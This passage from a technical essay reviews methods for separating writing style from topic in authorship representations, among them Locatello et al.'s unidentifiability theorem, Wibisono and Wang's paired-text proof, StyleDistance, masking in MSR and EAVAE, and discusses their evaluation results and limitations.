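The numbers $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and anyone who knows them can work out $s$ and $t$. A process that starts from $u$ and $v$ can therefore produce the same texts with the same frequencies. But if the topic changes from 1 to −1 while the style stays at 1, $u$ falls from 1.41 to 0 and $v$ rises from 0 to 1.41. A representation that separates $s$ from $t$ therefore mixes $u$ and $v$, and nothing in the texts favors either pair.

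The theorem states that infinitely many such mixtures exist whenever there are at least two independent, continuous factors, whether or not they follow a bell curve. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that unlimited data would not help. The solution is to provide labels or make assumptions about both the model and the data. A particular kind of network might still happen to find the right factors in a particular kind of data.

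Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to separate factors. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

Authorship training uses labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the labels may leave the same ambiguity. If every author had one style and one topic, $s$, $t$, $u$ and $v$ would all stay constant within an author's texts, and a network could use any of them to match those texts.

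### What pairs of texts add

Pairs of texts that share only their content, or only their style, can resolve the ambiguity between style and content. Wibisono and Wang (2026) prove a version of this in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*. They want to find which features of a text affect an outcome, such as how the wording of a course description affects enrolment. An instructor can change the wording but not the subject, so Wibisono and Wang need to separate the two.

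Let $a$ be the vector for a text with content $c$ and style $s$. One encoder turns it into a content vector $\gamma_C(a)$, another turns it into a style vector $\gamma_S(a)$, and a decoder $G$ tries to recover $a$ from the two. The proof requires three conditions:

- Texts with the same content and different styles have the same content vector.
- Texts with the same style and different contents have the same style vector.
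- The decoder recovers the original exactly, so $G(\gamma_C(a), \gamma_S(a)) = a$.

The first condition means that the content vector can depend only on content, and the second that the style vector can depend only on style. The third prevents either vector from losing information. If bees and trains had the same content vector, casual texts about the two would have identical pairs of vectors, and the decoder could not reconstruct both texts. Any two solutions differ only in how they encode the same contents and styles.

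The proof also assumes that every text has exactly one content and one style, and that the two are statistically independent. Real text often breaks the second assumption. Wegmann and Nguyen point out that some situations are associated with both a certain style and a certain content. Wibisono and Wang give an extreme example in which all positive reviews are about food and all negative ones are about drinks.

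Ordinary authorship data also violate the second condition. Two posts by the beekeeper are supposed to share a style and differ in content, but both are about bees, so a style vector that records "bees" can satisfy the training objective. The posts may not share a style either, if one is a joke and the other a complaint to the council. The theorem covers only networks that meet all three conditions perfectly, so it sets no limit on how much topic information could remain in the style vector of a network that nearly meets them.

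### Paraphrases that differ in one feature

For StyleDistance, Patel and colleagues chose 40 features of style, such as active voice, contractions and formal tone, and had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences for each. The sentences in a pair are near-paraphrases, but only one has the feature, or has more of it. The researchers took topics from random web pages to vary the content. Human annotators agreed with the intended labels 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

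Each training example has an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ that shares the feature but has different content, and a negative $n$ that lacks the feature. In half the examples the negative is a paraphrase of the anchor, and in the other half it is a paraphrase of the positive. If $d$ is the distance between two vectors, training reduces

$$\max\left(0,\; d(a,p)^2 - d(a,n)^2 + 0.1\right)$$

The loss is zero once the squared distance to the negative exceeds the squared distance to the positive by 0.1. When the negative is a paraphrase of the anchor, the network can reach zero loss only by giving the feature more weight than the content. But that feature is the only one the anchor and the positive are guaranteed to share. For example, two active sentences may be in different tenses, although tense is related to other features on the list.

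Patel and colleagues trained one version on these artificial examples alone. They trained another on an equal mix of these and the Reddit examples used for CISR, Wegmann and colleagues' network trained on authors from the same conversation. On STEL-or-Content, the first version averaged 0.31 and the second 0.29, compared with 0.22 for CISR and 0.05 for RoBERTa without further training.

This test closely resembles the training. Its sentences don't come from GPT-4, but all five features it covers are among the 40, and half the training examples have the same form as a test item. Patel and colleagues dealt with the overlap in features by leaving features out and retraining the artificial-only version.

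| Left out of training | Formality | Complexity | Number substitution | Contractions | Emoji | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| The tested features | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| The tested features and similar ones | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

They conclude that the method generalises reasonably well, since even the last version keeps half of the improvement over RoBERTa. But when the tested features are left out of training, the average is no better than CISR's 0.22. The score for contractions drops from 0.22 to zero, so examples of other features did not teach this network to put contractions ahead of content. The method may therefore miss the many habits in a person's style that nobody has listed.

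*mStyleDistance* applied the method to nine other languages and repeated the check. The average score fell from 0.38 to 0.31 when the researchers removed the tested features, and stayed at 0.31 when they also removed similar ones. However, one of the four tested features is positivity, so the "paraphrases" for that feature can reverse what the text claims.

Authorship verification is less similar to the artificial examples. On PAN competition data from 2011 to 2015, the mixed version of StyleDistance averaged an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.56 for CISR. Patel and colleagues also had the mixed version choose between a genuine text by an author and an imitation. It was right 46% of the time, which was the best result among the models they compared but below the 50% expected from guessing.

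### Random masking

*Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* trains a multilingual network, MSR, on author labels and uses masking to reduce its reliance on topic. The method treats the most frequent tokens in the training text as function words, which works in any language without special software. It masks the remaining tokens at random at a rate of 20%, choosing different ones at each training step. The network can still learn that an author prefers "kids" to "children", because those words often stay visible. Each batch contains texts in only one language, so the network can't rule out wrong authors just by recognising the language.

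The researchers tested the masking separately on English. Recall in the top eight rose from 22.60% to 24.66% on the kinds of source used in training, and from 14.64% to 16.24% on other kinds, so the gain carries over to new sources. But both tests are author searches, like the training task, and topic can help with those. The researchers also chose the 20% masking rate because the most authors were found at that rate in a trial, without considering how much topic each rate removed.

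They suggest that random masking also helps by showing the network many versions of each text. As with UAR, a control that hides random words of every kind would show how much of the gain comes from hiding content. In STEB, MSR had one of the highest scores on the tests where topic can help and one of the lowest on those where it can't, which suggests that it still relies considerably on topic.

### Separate encoders for style and content

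Man, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, gave style and content an encoder each. They train their system, EAVAE, as follows:

1. Train a style encoder on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors, using contrastive learning. For each document, the wrong answers include texts by other authors that share many words with it.
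2. Add a second encoder for content, starting from a general-purpose model of meaning.
3. Train a language model to reconstruct each document from its style vector and content vector.
4. Train the same language model as a discriminator. From two style vectors, it decides whether the documents have the same author, and from two content vectors, whether they have the same content. It also explains each decision in words.

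For steps 3 and 4, the researchers chose 132,000 pairs in which topic is misleading because either one author wrote about different topics or different authors wrote about similar topics.

A single vector used for reconstruction has to contain the topic. With a second encoder, the content vector can supply the topic, so the style vector doesn't need to contain it. The style vector can still contain it, though, because the discriminator only tests whether each vector is informative about its own attribute, not whether the style vector also reveals the topic.

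Man and colleagues also assume that the two vectors, $z_s$ and $z_c$, are independent for a given document $d$:

$$q(z_s, z_c \mid d) = q(z_s \mid d)\, q(z_c \mid d)$$

The encoders add random noise to each vector, and this equation makes the noise in one vector independent of the noise in the other. The equation would still hold if both encoders recorded that a post was about bees. Training therefore relies mainly on the misleading pairs to keep topic out.

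On HRS, a collection of documents from five websites, EAVAE reached an average MRR of 0.473, compared with 0.292 for UAR. EAVAE scored 0.412 after step 1 alone, 0.445 with a single encoder for both attributes, and 0.454 without the discriminator. The later steps help to find authors. But the researchers tested EAVAE only on finding authors and detecting AI-written text, and neither task measures how much topic remains in the style vector. The same kinds of text, Amazon reviews and Stack Exchange posts, also appear in both the pretraining and test data.

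In one example, the discriminator's explanation mixes style with topic. For two recipe reviews by the same author, it lists as stylistic evidence both informal phrases such as "to die for" and the fact that each review describes the author's own changes to the recipe. The second item is at least partly about topic. A topic classifier trained on the style vectors, or a forced choice between style and content, would test more directly whether the vectors separate style from topic.

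### Four losses

Wibisono and Wang turned the three conditions of their theorem into losses and added a fourth loss. This fourth loss combines the style vector of one text with the content vector of another and measures how far the result is from the nearest real combination. A small distance suggests that any style can go with any content, as the method requires.

Wibisono and Wang began by probing StyleDistance and CISR with template sentences such as "This tempeh is forgettable and lifeless", treating the food or drink as content and the adjectives as style. A classifier could tell food from drink with 97% accuracy from StyleDistance's vectors and 96% from CISR's, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that both retain a large amount of content. But the probe doesn't measure how much that content affects the distances between vectors.

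They then trained their own method on sentences of this kind. A classifier using its style vectors could tell positive from negative adjectives perfectly but could tell food from drink only 52% of the time. With the content vectors, accuracy was 100% for food or drink and 53% for the adjectives. So the method separated style from content on the template it was trained on. StyleDistance and CISR weren't trained on these sentences or on this definition of content, so the drop from 97% to 52% doesn't show that the new method would do better on ordinary text.

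The reconstructions were also only approximate. "This broccoli is magnificent and flavorful" became "This broccoli is delicious and delicious", so the vectors preserved the positive tone but not the choice of adjectives, which is a large part of what usually counts as style.

The method failed on 20,000 real news headlines, for which the researchers left out the fourth loss. For each headline, Llama 3.1 8B wrote one with the same content in a different style, and another with the same grammatical structure but about university life. The resulting style vectors mostly captured grammatical structure. When the researchers combined the content of "West Australians boast about their abundance of lettuce" with the style of a headline about flights to Vietnam, they got "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians". The researchers attribute the failure to their narrow definition of style.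 Another possible cause is that the same-style headlines were all about university life, whereas the theorem requires independently chosen contents.

In a third experiment, on artificial restaurant reviews, sentiment counted as content, whereas in the food and drink experiment it had counted as style. The researchers rewrote ten reviews in 100 styles each, and on average nine of the ten kept their original sentiment. The same method can therefore learn sentiment as either style or content, depending on how the researcher builds the pairs.

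### The cost of removing topic

Suppose any of 100 people could have written a post. Ten of them write in a matching style, and two of those ten usually write about the post's subject. If one of those two wrote it, a model that uses both style and topic has a one in two chance of picking the right person, and a model that uses only style has a one in ten chance. But if the author has taken up a new subject, the first model will rule out the right person, while the second still has a one in ten chance.

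Liu and colleagues' Bible classifiers fit this pattern. Training them on fully shared content made them less accurate when content predicted the translation and much more accurate when it didn't.

*Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* also compares existing representations on its English author search. The table gives the percentage recall in the top eight. Only the two RoBERTa networks had training data that included the sources in the first column.

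| Representation | Sources used to train RoBERTa | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on authors, random masking | 24.66 | 16.24 |
| RoBERTa trained on authors, no masking | 22.60 | 14.64 |
| UAR | 10.35 | 11.79 |
| StyleDistance | 3.16 | 4.86 |
| CISR | 1.50 | 2.75 |

The two representations designed to ignore content find far fewer authors than the others, even on sources that none of the RoBERTa networks were trained on. The researchers attribute this to the representations' purpose, which is to reduce dependence on topic rather than to find authors. Other differences probably contribute. CISR was trained on far fewer authors than UAR, and half of StyleDistance's training data consists of artificial sentences with no author. Measuring how much removing topic reduces the number of authors found would require training one network on the same authors with different degrees of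 topic control, then testing each version both on authors who keep to their subjects and on authors who change them.
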